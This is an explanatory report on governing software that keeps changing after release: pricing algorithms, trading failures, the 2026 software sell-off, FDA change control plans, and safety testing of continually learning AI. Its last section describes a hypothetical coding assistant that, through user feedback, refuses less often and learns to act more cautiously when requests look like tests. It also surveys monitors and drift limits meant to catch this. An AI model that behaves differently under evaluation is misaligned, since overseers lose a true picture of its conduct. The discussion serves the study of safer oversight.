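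These measures apply more easily to the RealPage case than to the simulations. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied shared no confidential data, and no person agreed to anything. Two shops that bought different programs and never spoke would be hard to prosecute under rules about data sharing or agreements, even if their prices rose in the same way.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. If the program keeps learning, though, the version they receive may differ from the one that set the disputed prices, so the firm would have to keep old copies. Regulators would also need the competitors' programs, because a program that keeps prices high with its usual rival may price competitively against an unfamiliar one. Fish and colleagues quote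 a Justice Department official as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," a signal that firms cannot blame the software.

### Pricing software's three times

The programs in the simulations update once per period, which could be anything from a second to a day. Each period, a Q-learning program changes one number in its table, and a language model rewrites its notes. It is unknown how often the German stations' software or RealPage's learned from new data.

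In the simulations, Q-learning takes up to 850,000 periods to settle, though prices begin to rise much sooner. The lag before language models have an effect is at most 250 periods. The published summary does not give the lag for the German stations.

The legal response in the RealPage case took about 21 months from the Justice Department's lawsuit to the approved settlement. It took more than seven and a half years if counted from October 2018, when the period covered by the renters' settlements begins.

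## Stock markets and the speed of software

Share prices can change many times a second, so software can affect them much sooner than it affects rents or petrol prices. A program can move prices directly by trading, and can do serious damage within minutes. New software can also move prices indirectly, when investors guess how it will affect the companies they own. Those guesses move prices within days, but the business changes investors expect may take years or never happen.

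### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn, but the case shows how fast a bad update to any kind of program can do harm.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split large orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

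1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
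4. When the market opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders for shares the customers had already received.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. Other investors were affected too, because the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

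Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the orders in about a second. Even a $100 million limit would have halted them in well under a minute.

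Knight's staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, because the switch then turned on Power Peg there as well. The old code was no longer safe with the orders it was receiving. By contrast, OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because the older model still worked with the rest of ChatGPT. A developer that restores an old checkpoint could have the same problem as Knight if the tools around the model have changed since it was saved.

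In October 2013, 441 days after the failure, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. By then, Knight had merged with another trading firm. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

### The flash crash and the safeguards after it

On 6 May 2010, another program that did not learn helped to cause the flash crash, in which US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the contracts, worth over $4 billion, in about 20 minutes.

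The rule made sense only if a busy market had plenty of buyers. But fast traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. If volume rose from 40,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, the algorithm's target rose from 3,600 to 7,200, even if nobody new wanted to buy.

Bad economic news from Europe contributed to the disruption along with the algorithm. Chilton (2010) points out in *Crash Cart* that the news had already made traders nervous and buyers scarce. Chilton, who was a commissioner at the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), adds that the disruption spread to other markets within minutes, as traders who profit from price differences moved between them.

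The futures price began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. The CFTC and SEC's final report explaining the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), appeared 147 days later, though regulators began to add safeguards before then.

| Date | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | Exchanges begin to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moves 10% within five minutes |
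| November 2010 | The SEC adopts the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls against mistaken orders |
| April 2013 | Price bands begin to block trades too far from a share's recent average, and new market-wide halts apply when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% |

These pauses, known as circuit breakers, can work even when nobody understands what has gone wrong, so they can work on a program that changes every hour as well as on one that never changes. But they respond to sudden price movements, so they would not stop software that slowly learned to trade in a way that harmed other investors.

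### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji looked for harm of that slower kind in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 working paper. They simulated a market in which a few traders know what an asset is really worth. These informed traders are Q-learning programs, like the ones that learned to keep prices high in simulated shops. The traders can't communicate or see each other's orders.

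The other participants are simpler. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and another group of investors responds only to the price. A market maker sees the combined orders of the informed and noise traders but not who placed them. It sets the price using what it has learned from past data.

An informed trader's profit is (v − p)x, where v is the asset's true value, p is the price and x is the number of units the trader buys. Buying more units also pushes up p, which reduces the profit on every unit. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 10 more than everyone else thinks, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. The noise traders' orders average zero. (These numbers are invented, and in the full model the market maker adjusts how strongly the price responds.)

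| What the two traders do | Units bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3.33 each | 6.67 | 11.1 each |
| Both hold back | 2.5 each | 5 | 12.5 each |
| One holds back, the other does not | 2.5 and 3.75 | 6.25 | 9.4 and 14.1 |

The two traders earn more when both hold back, but each would earn still more by buying extra while the other holds back. In the simulations, the programs learned to hold back anyway and earned more than competing traders would. Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms behind this.

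When there is little random trading, the programs use the price to deter each other from trading too much. An unusually large rise suggests that the other program bought too much, and the first responds by trading aggressively for a while, which makes overbuying unprofitable. Random trading weakens this mechanism because it can also cause large rises.

When there is a lot of random trading, the high profits come from a flaw in how the programs learn. Random trading moves the price by a random amount, and the effect on profit is that amount multiplied by the size of the order, so large orders have more variable results. If a large order happens to do badly, it gets a low score in the program's table, and the program stops trying it, so the score is never corrected. A score that is too high falls as the program keeps using that order. Over time, the programs settle on small orders. Dou and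 colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it requires no threat of punishment.

Researchers who study pricing programs disagree over the same distinction, with some attributing the programs' behavior to punishment and others to habit. Both can occur in this market, depending on the amount of noise. Either way, the price reflects less of what the informed traders know. In the example above, the price moves half of the way to the true value when they hold back and two thirds of the way when they compete. Dou and colleagues also find that the market can become less liquid, which makes trading more expensive for other people.

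This result comes from a simulation and is not evidence that trading firms' software behaves this way. The simulated programs learn the asset's true value after every round, while a real investor may wait months to find out whether a share was cheap. Programs that trade over seconds get feedback much sooner, so the model fits them better. New traders could also enter a real market and take the profit the programs leave behind.

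### Many firms with similar models

Regulators also worry about firms whose programs act alike because they use similar models or data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned in its April 2025 paper *Financial Stability in Focus* that such firms could take similar positions and then sell at the same time in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

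Funds that use similar software are more likely to sell at the same time. Suppose each of 100 funds has a 5% chance of selling heavily on any given day. If they decide independently, five sell on an average day, and 15 or more sell together about once in 29 years. If all 100 follow the same model, the average is still five a day, but on one day in 20 they all sell at once. Real funds fall between these extremes. Checking each fund's software separately would not show how close they are to either one, because each fund sells equally often in both cases.

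The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, also listed correlated behaviour as a risk in an October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. Neither body reported a crash caused by similar AI models.

### The sell-off of February 2026

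Software can also move share prices without making trades. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The plug-ins added instructions and tools for jobs in law, sales, marketing and data analysis, so releasing them required no change to the model's weights.

Shares in companies that sell software and data for those jobs fell sharply on Tuesday 3 February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

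| Company or index | Main business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal and tax information, news | Nearly 18% |
| RELX | Legal, scientific and risk data | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Professional information and software | About 13% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | 0.84% |

Reuters was reporting on its own parent company, Thomson Reuters. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* gives a slightly smaller fall of 16% for Thomson Reuters and similar figures for the other two.

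The plug-ins probably triggered the falls, given the timing and the companies involved, but they don't explain everything. RELX shares had already been falling for a year. Earlier that week, a Canadian bank had cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. Some advertising companies also fell, including Publicis, but it had published its results that day. Investors were already nervous about AI, and the plug-ins gave them a specific reason to sell.

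The total loss is also unclear. The Law Gazette reports that Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and related legal technology companies lost more than $285 billion in five trading days. That figure must include many other businesses, because RELX, one of the largest legal publishers, was worth only about £52 billion in October, after its shares had partly recovered.

Some analysts thought the market had overreacted. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, quoted by S&P Global, called investors' assumptions "extremely overblown" because many customers would not risk their data on a hasty move to AI. Anthropic advised that licensed lawyers review the plug-in's work, according to DIGIT.

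### Why prices can fall before sales do

A share's price depends on profits many years ahead, so it can fall a long way while this year's sales stay the same. In a standard formula, the price is D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r is the return investors require and g is the dividend's expected growth rate. If r is 8% and g is 5%, the share is worth 33.3 times the dividend. If investors lower g by half a point, to 4.5%, it is worth 28.6 times the dividend, a fall of 14%, which is as large as RELX's.

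The wider sell-off followed this pattern. The S&P 500's software and services index lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April, according to CNA's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown's *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* (2026) reports that shares in the S&P 500's software companies, weighted equally, had fallen 27% on average by 10 April, although the companies' results were "broadly fine". The median share price fell from 26.6 to 17.5 times expected profits, so investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit.

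By October, the average software share had regained about 94% of its loss. The median price was still only about 17 times expected profits, much lower than in January, so most of the recovery came from higher profit forecasts. The lower multiple suggests that some of investors' worry about the long term remained.

The recovery also left some companies behind. Shares in Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30% for the year, and those in the tax software company Intuit were down 58%, according to *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (هيربرت, 2026), an Arabic news report from November. Shares in the security company CrowdStrike had risen 72%.

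### The legal publishers nine months later

The legal publishers kept growing. Thomson Reuters' third-quarter revenue was 10% higher than a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast for the year (The Business Times, *Thomson Reuters posts higher Q3 revenue, lifts 2026 forecast*, 2026). RELX's underlying revenue grew 7% in the first nine months and 10% in its legal division (RTTNews, *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook*, 2026). Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported growth of 6%, the same as a year earlier.

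These results are good evidence against a rapid collapse, but they cannot rule out a slow loss of customers. Recurring revenue such as subscriptions makes up 85% of Wolters Kluwer's sales, according to Boursorama's *Wolters Kluwer progresse après son point d'activité à neuf mois* (2026). If a tenth of a publisher's customers decided in February to leave, and their three-year contracts expired at an even rate, only a quarter of them would have left after nine months, reducing revenue by 2.5%. New sales and price rises could easily hide a loss of that size.

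AI had also begun to change the publishers' sales and costs. About 34% of the value of Thomson Reuters' contracts involved generative AI in the third quarter, up from 24% in 2025. Profit margins in its legal division fell from 49% to 46.6%, partly because of spending on AI and redundancy payments. The shares fell 7% on the day of the results. *Le chiffre d'affaires de Thomson Reuters progresse* (Li and Soni, 2026) reports that some investors were worried about the cost of AI. In February, investors had worried that AI would take away the company's customers.

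Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX had recovered only part of their losses. Thomson Reuters was down 33% for the year on 3 February and more than 14% on 3 November. RELX traded at 2,980 pence in October, above its February low of just over 2,000 pence but below the record of 4,205 pence that dpa-AFX's *RELX-Aktie tiefer* gives for February 2025.

So investors may have correctly predicted the direction of change but misjudged its speed. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told CNA that the real test for software companies could come in the second half of 2027, when more computing capacity might make AI coding a bigger threat.

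### The markets' three times

None of the real cases involved software known to be learning from its use, so we can infer little about continual learning from the update intervals below. The other two times would still matter if the software did learn.

| Case | Update interval | Effect lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One update, installed over several days | Minutes after the market opened | About 45 minutes to stop the orders, 441 days to the SEC's penalty |
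| Flash crash, 2010 | Not applicable | Minutes | Five seconds for the automatic pause once triggered, five weeks to the first new circuit breakers |
| Claude Cowork plug-ins, 2026 | One release | Two trading days for share prices, no clear loss of legal publishers' revenue after nine months | Not applicable |
| Simulated learning traders | One trading round | Unknown in real time | Not applicable |

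## Medical devices approved together with their future changes

Stock exchanges pause trading after a price has jumped, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to act earlier. The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and many manufacturers need its permission before they can sell a device. Software counts as a device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. If such software keeps learning, the version doctors use next year may differ from the one the FDA examined, so the agency now reviews some future changes together with the device.

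### Locked software

The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, notes that the agency had typically cleared only "locked" algorithms until then. A locked algorithm does not change with use, so it gives the same result each time it receives the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, so it might read the same X-ray differently in June than in May.

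The FDA was cautious because it checks a device using the manufacturer's tests of one version, and the results are evidence about that version only. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this "the update problem" and notes that the existing rules suited products that do not change, such as drugs.

Manufacturers can update locked software, but they have to seek authorization again before releasing a significant change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says this generally requires either a supplement to the original approval or a new 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer has to collect new test data, have specialists label it, write up the results and answer the reviewers' questions. If this took six months, a company that made one change at a time could improve its device at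 most twice a year, and many small improvements would not be worth the effort.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The 2019 paper proposed a "predetermined change control plan". A manufacturer would include the plan in its first application, describing how it expected the software to change and how it would control the risks. Changes covered by the plan would not need another review. The FDA warned that it might need new legal powers to adopt this approach fully.

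A US law enacted on 29 December 2022 allows the FDA to approve a medical device together with a plan for its future changes. A change consistent with the approved plan needs no new submission. The FDA can require the manufacturer to update the device's labelling, meet performance requirements and notify people if the device does not work as intended.

Under another provision, a company that claims its new device is equivalent to one with a change plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a version no reviewer had seen could become the standard for the next product.

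The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 4 December 2024. It issued a further version in August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), this version also covers labelling and quality-control duties and includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a change. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists guidance on such plans for medical devices more generally among the FDA's priorities for 2026.

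### The three parts of a plan

Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours on CT scans. It has tested the software on scanners from two manufacturers and wants to retrain it for others as hospitals buy them. (The company and its figures are invented.)

| Part of the plan | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance they should reach | Retraining for CT scanners from other manufacturers, with the same purpose and patients |
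| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release | Separate test scans from several hospitals, with floors of 90% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | More hospitals can use the software, but it might get worse on the old scanners, so the company retests those too |

Sensitivity is the share of people with tumours whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without tumours whom it correctly leaves alone. A measured score can be too high by luck, so the protocol requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay above the floor. For a score p measured on n scans, the lower end is roughly

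p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The company trains two candidate versions and tests both on 1,000 scans from a new scanner.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 372 of 400 (93%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Lower end for sensitivity | 90.5% | 92.9% |
| Healthy scans left alone | 528 of 600 (88%) | 510 of 600 (85%) |
| Lower end for specificity | 85.4% | 82.1% |
| Allowed under the plan | Yes | No |

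Version B finds more tumours. If 200 of every 10,000 patients have a tumour, B would find 190 and A would find 186. But B would also raise 1,470 false alarms, compared with 1,176 for A. Some doctors might accept that trade-off, but the company must apply the floors it has already set and cannot choose new ones after seeing the results.

The size of the test also matters. If Version A scored the same 93% on only 100 scans with tumours, the lower end would be 88%, and the company could not release it.

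Retraining on scans from new scanners can also make the software worse at reading scans from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A third version might find 96% of tumours on the new scanner but only 88% on the old ones. If it were tested on 400 scans with tumours from each group, it would average 92%, with the lower end of the confidence interval just above 90%. It would pass if the protocol pooled the scans, so the protocol should set a separate minimum for each group.

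Frequent updates also raise the chance that some version passes this sensitivity test by luck. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company tests 20 such versions on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A device that changed every day could reach 20 tests within a month, so it would need a stricter test or a much larger supply of labelled scans.

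The makers of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs without surgery, have used a plan like this to update it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The protocol also compared the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients, to check that it was not meaningfully worse. Fixed targets guard against a slow decline in which each version is slightly worse than the last, which Cursor's release tests could miss.

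### Changes that still need a review

The appendix to the FDA's 2019 paper describes three hypothetical devices. The agency was only inviting comments then, but the examples give a good idea of which changes it would allow without a new review.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that may need a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive care patients | Fewer false alarms, with no loss of sensitivity | Predicting a crisis 15 minutes ahead |
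| Phone app that helps dermatologists judge skin lesions | Support for two more phones | A version for patients |
| Software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Alerting nurses as well as radiologists | Detecting pneumonia |

In the intensive care example, the manufacturer retrains the alarm to catch more crises. Its sensitivity stays the same, but it can now warn staff 15 minutes earlier, which could help patients much more. The manufacturer may still have to wait for the FDA to review this change, because nobody planned for it and the tests in the protocol were not designed for predictions. The nurses' alert also changes how hospitals use the software, but the manufacturer had described that change beforehand and set a performance threshold for it.

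A plan therefore suits predictable improvements. Changing the plan will usually require a new submission, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

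The FDA's 2024 guidance allows for devices whose software changes the model automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", as well as devices whose changes need human action. A device could in principle retrain itself overnight if each new version followed the authorised protocol.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used the option so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of 794 AI devices the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers saw a "missed opportunity" and suspected barriers that nobody has yet identified.

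*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reported a much higher count for a single year, finding plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The two results are hard to reconcile. If 28 of the 43 plans came in 2024, only 15 would be left for 2023 and 2025, yet *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 for radiology devices in 2025 alone. Inconsistent records may explain part of the discrepancy. The radiology study had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its published summaries for nine of the 34 devices it examined.

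Most of the changes described for those 34 devices involved retraining on more data, supporting more equipment or improving the algorithm, as in the CT example. The researchers also scored each device's public documents on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance, and the average was five.

Few medical devices on the American market, and probably none, learn continuously in use. Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on sale in December 2024 as locked. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for supervising adaptive medical AI, says that marketed devices are still generally locked after authorisation. It counts more than 1,500 authorised devices by June 2026. Even changes covered by a device's approved plan go through controlled testing first.

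A shortage of good feedback may explain some of this. Cursor learns within the hour whether a programmer kept an edit, but a hospital may need a biopsy or months of follow-up to learn whether a scan showed a tumour.

### When a locked device gets worse

An AI model can become less accurate even if its software stays the same, because patients, medical practice and measuring equipment change after its training data is collected. This is called clinical performance drift. It differs from the drift in GPT-4 between March and June 2023, which involved a change to the software.

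There is little public evidence of how fast the performance of marketed devices declines, partly because the FDA's main reporting system is a database of adverse events. According to *AEGIS*, this database cannot capture a slow loss of accuracy, which is not a reportable event. A doctor might report one badly missed tumour, but only someone who keeps count would notice a rise in misses from seven to twelve per hundred tumours.

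A single hospital would struggle to notice a fall in the software's sensitivity. Suppose it scans 1,000 people a month, of whom 20 have a tumour, and sensitivity falls from 93% to 88%. Missed tumours would rise from about 1.4 to 2.4 a month. By the rule of thumb used for the booking assistant's faulty functions, telling the two rates apart takes about 550 patients with tumours from before the fall and 550 from after it, and the hospital would need more than two years to scan each group. A manufacturer that pooled the results of 100 such hospitals could collect 550 in about eight days. It would then have to wait to learn which of the people the software had cleared had tumours, and pooling could still hide a problem that affected only one hospital.

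A plan could require the manufacturer to retrain the software once performance falls below a stated level. The review of radiology devices found neither such triggers nor continuous performance monitoring in the FDA's public summaries. The confidential plans may contain both, but hospitals and patients cannot check. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that existing guidance does not specify how to quantify safety over time. It suggests measures such as whether a model's predicted risks stay accurate, meaning that about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% fall ill.

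On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for practical advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

### Whether other regulators could copy it

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls the plan the "regulatory hinge" for medical software that improves itself. There is a good argument for using the idea elsewhere too, because a regulator that examines every version will either fall behind or slow the updates down. If it examines the procedure for making changes instead, it can do most of the work once, and the company can then release new versions without a separate review of each. The EU has a similar rule for changes planned in advance.

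The approach depends on conditions that medical devices often meet and many other products do not. The CT software performs one task, so a test can cover most of what matters. Doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had a tumour. The manufacturer knows which hospitals use its product and can warn them about a change. In Dabek and colleagues' sample, 70% of the devices with a notification plan relied on updated labels or instructions, while 30% used direct correspondence.

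The FDA's method is a better model for a fraud detector or a credit-scoring program than for a general chatbot, which has hundreds of millions of users with different purposes. There is no agreed measure of good advice equivalent to a medical device's sensitivity score. A change control plan built on OpenAI's automated tests would have allowed the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because none of those tests measured flattery. Even for fraud detection or credit scoring, someone would have to set the minimum scores and check the results.

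Approving changes in advance also works only if the developer can describe them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. A language model can gain abilities during training that nobody planned, much like the 15-minute warning in the FDA's example.

### Language models in medicine

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA had begun to consider how it might review one, and on 18 August it released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA (2026) set 19 October as the deadline for comments.

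According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA proposes to judge a program's risk by how strongly it directs someone towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and by what happens if its output is wrong. A program that drafts a summary for a doctor to check would be rated much less risky than one that changes a drug dose on its own.

The agency asks about a "competency-based" approach to testing before release (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Examiners already assess doctors' competence from a sample of cases, since they cannot test every case a doctor might meet. But a language model can do well on one phrasing of a question and badly on another, so a sample that is adequate for a doctor may be too small for a model.

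Many medical products would run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company developed. The FDA suggests that this company could submit a file about its model, and device makers could then use the file in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

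That arrangement would help with testing but not give the device maker control over updates. The maker cannot write a protocol for changes that its supplier makes without notice. It could insist on a fixed version for as long as the device is on sale, but the supplier might want to retire that version sooner.

Even a fixed version may not be locked in the FDA's sense. Language models often vary their answers at random, and a medical assistant that kept notes from earlier cases would also change with use. A plan that covered only retraining would leave out changes to the notes.

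### The devices' three times

Locked devices change only when the manufacturer releases a new version, and how often this happens is unknown. Published counts of plans for future changes do not show how often manufacturers have used the plans.

How soon a decline in a device's performance would affect patients is also unknown. They could start to miss out on treatment in the first month, long before a single hospital could confirm the decline.

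No measurements are available of how long it takes to respond when a device slowly gets worse. Congress passed the law about three years and eight months after the FDA's discussion paper, and the FDA published final guidance nearly two years after that.

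## Laws and safety tests written for a fixed product

Makers of some medical software can have the FDA approve planned changes in advance, but most other AI products have no such arrangement. Safety researchers usually test a model shortly before release. If the model keeps learning from its users, the test results gradually go out of date, which also weakens laws that rely on them.

### How a test result goes out of date

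The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to explain the problem. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit security holes. If its weights stay frozen, those findings hold until the next version. If CodeBot instead adjusts its weights whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, the findings can become false in several ways.

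CodeBot may gain abilities that nobody meant to give it. Security researchers discuss weaknesses in software for good reasons, and a model that learns from their sessions gets better at exploiting those weaknesses.

CodeBot may also refuse less often. Suppose that of every 100 users who object to a refusal, 99 are doing authorised security work and one is an attacker. All of them are pleased when CodeBot gives in, so training makes it more likely to give in next time. The attacker's feedback looks the same as everyone else's because the harm happens outside the conversation.

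CodeBot could learn to behave more cautiously when a request looks like a test, and then the test would no longer show how it treats ordinary users. New learning could also overwrite the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because both are stored in the same weights. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, scychan adds that many methods for making models behave well assume a single model that stays the same.

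The Oxford post describes continual learning in the leading general models as still some way off. Cursor already retrains its Composer model as often as every five hours, but it tests each checkpoint before releasing it. Testing before release is therefore still possible if the tests fit within the retraining cycle. Tests for dangerous abilities take longer, because experts have to probe the model with increasingly sophisticated requests. If those tests took three days, Cursor could replace the model 14 times before they were finished.

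### Drift limits, logs and repeated tests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four remedies and says that none is fully developed.

| Remedy | How it would work | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Drift limits | The developer retests the model once it has moved a set distance from the tested version | A measure of distance that picks up dangerous changes |
| Update logs | The developer records what the model learned from its users | Storage for billions of tokens per cycle at Cursor's scale, and protection for users' private data |
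| Separate parts | Safe behaviour stays in weights that never change, while other weights learn | A reliable way to keep the two apart |
| Continuous certification | A regulator watches the model's behaviour in real time | Permanent access, and enough staff to act on what they see |

A drift limit is probably the easiest of these to write into a rule, but an average can hide the changes that matter most. If one request in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, a model could go from refusing all such requests to answering all of them while the other 99.999% of its replies stay the same. Its average drift would barely change. The developer would have to measure drift separately on a set of dangerous requests.

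A model that learns from its conversations can also learn from repeated tests, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. The developer could switch learning off during a test and discard the session afterwards, but an outside tester would need some way to confirm this.

Researchers could also look inside the model. If they knew which 50 internal features made it refuse harmful requests, they could check those 50 after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might notice the features weakening before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods mostly describe a model that isn't changing, and following a feature through a million updates is an unsolved problem.

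### Testing where a system could end up

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues want testers to study how a system's behaviour develops over time, rather than how one version behaves. They include systems that keep notes even though their weights stay frozen. The Oxford post leaves these out because somebody can delete a harmful note. Yet an assistant with a million users and a memory file for each is in effect a million slightly different systems, and nobody can test every one after every change.

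Their method has three steps.

1. Simulated users talk to many copies of the system over many sessions. Some behave like ordinary customers, and others try to push the system towards harmful behaviour.
2. At regular intervals, the testers pause the learning and measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do.
3. They use these histories to estimate how often ordinary use leads somewhere dangerous, and to train a monitor that predicts where a real copy is heading.

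Even a large trial of this kind would leave considerable uncertainty. If 1,000 simulated histories all ended well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, ten million users would experience 30,000 failures. The estimate also depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two deeper obstacles. One is chaos, which is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks. If a small difference between two copies of a system doubled every ten sessions, it would be about 1,000 times larger after 100 sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about 33 sessions. The other is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour. Every simulated history might settle into a harmless pattern, while a rare sequence of requests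 leads to a harmful one.

Developers could design systems to make both problems less likely. A system might stop learning once it reached the limit of change that a forecast can cover, or a monitor might pause the learning and restore an earlier state when predictions became unreliable. Such a pause would resemble the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, though a share price is much easier to measure than a tendency to deceive. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no trial of the full method they propose. They say only experiments on existing systems can show how serious the obstacles are.

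### The EU AI Act's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act covers software that learns after release. Its definition says an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning it can change while in use. Because of the word "may", the Act also applies to systems that stop learning before release.

The most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or medical diagnosis. Before selling one, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements in areas such as accuracy, data and human oversight. The provider often does this assessment itself.

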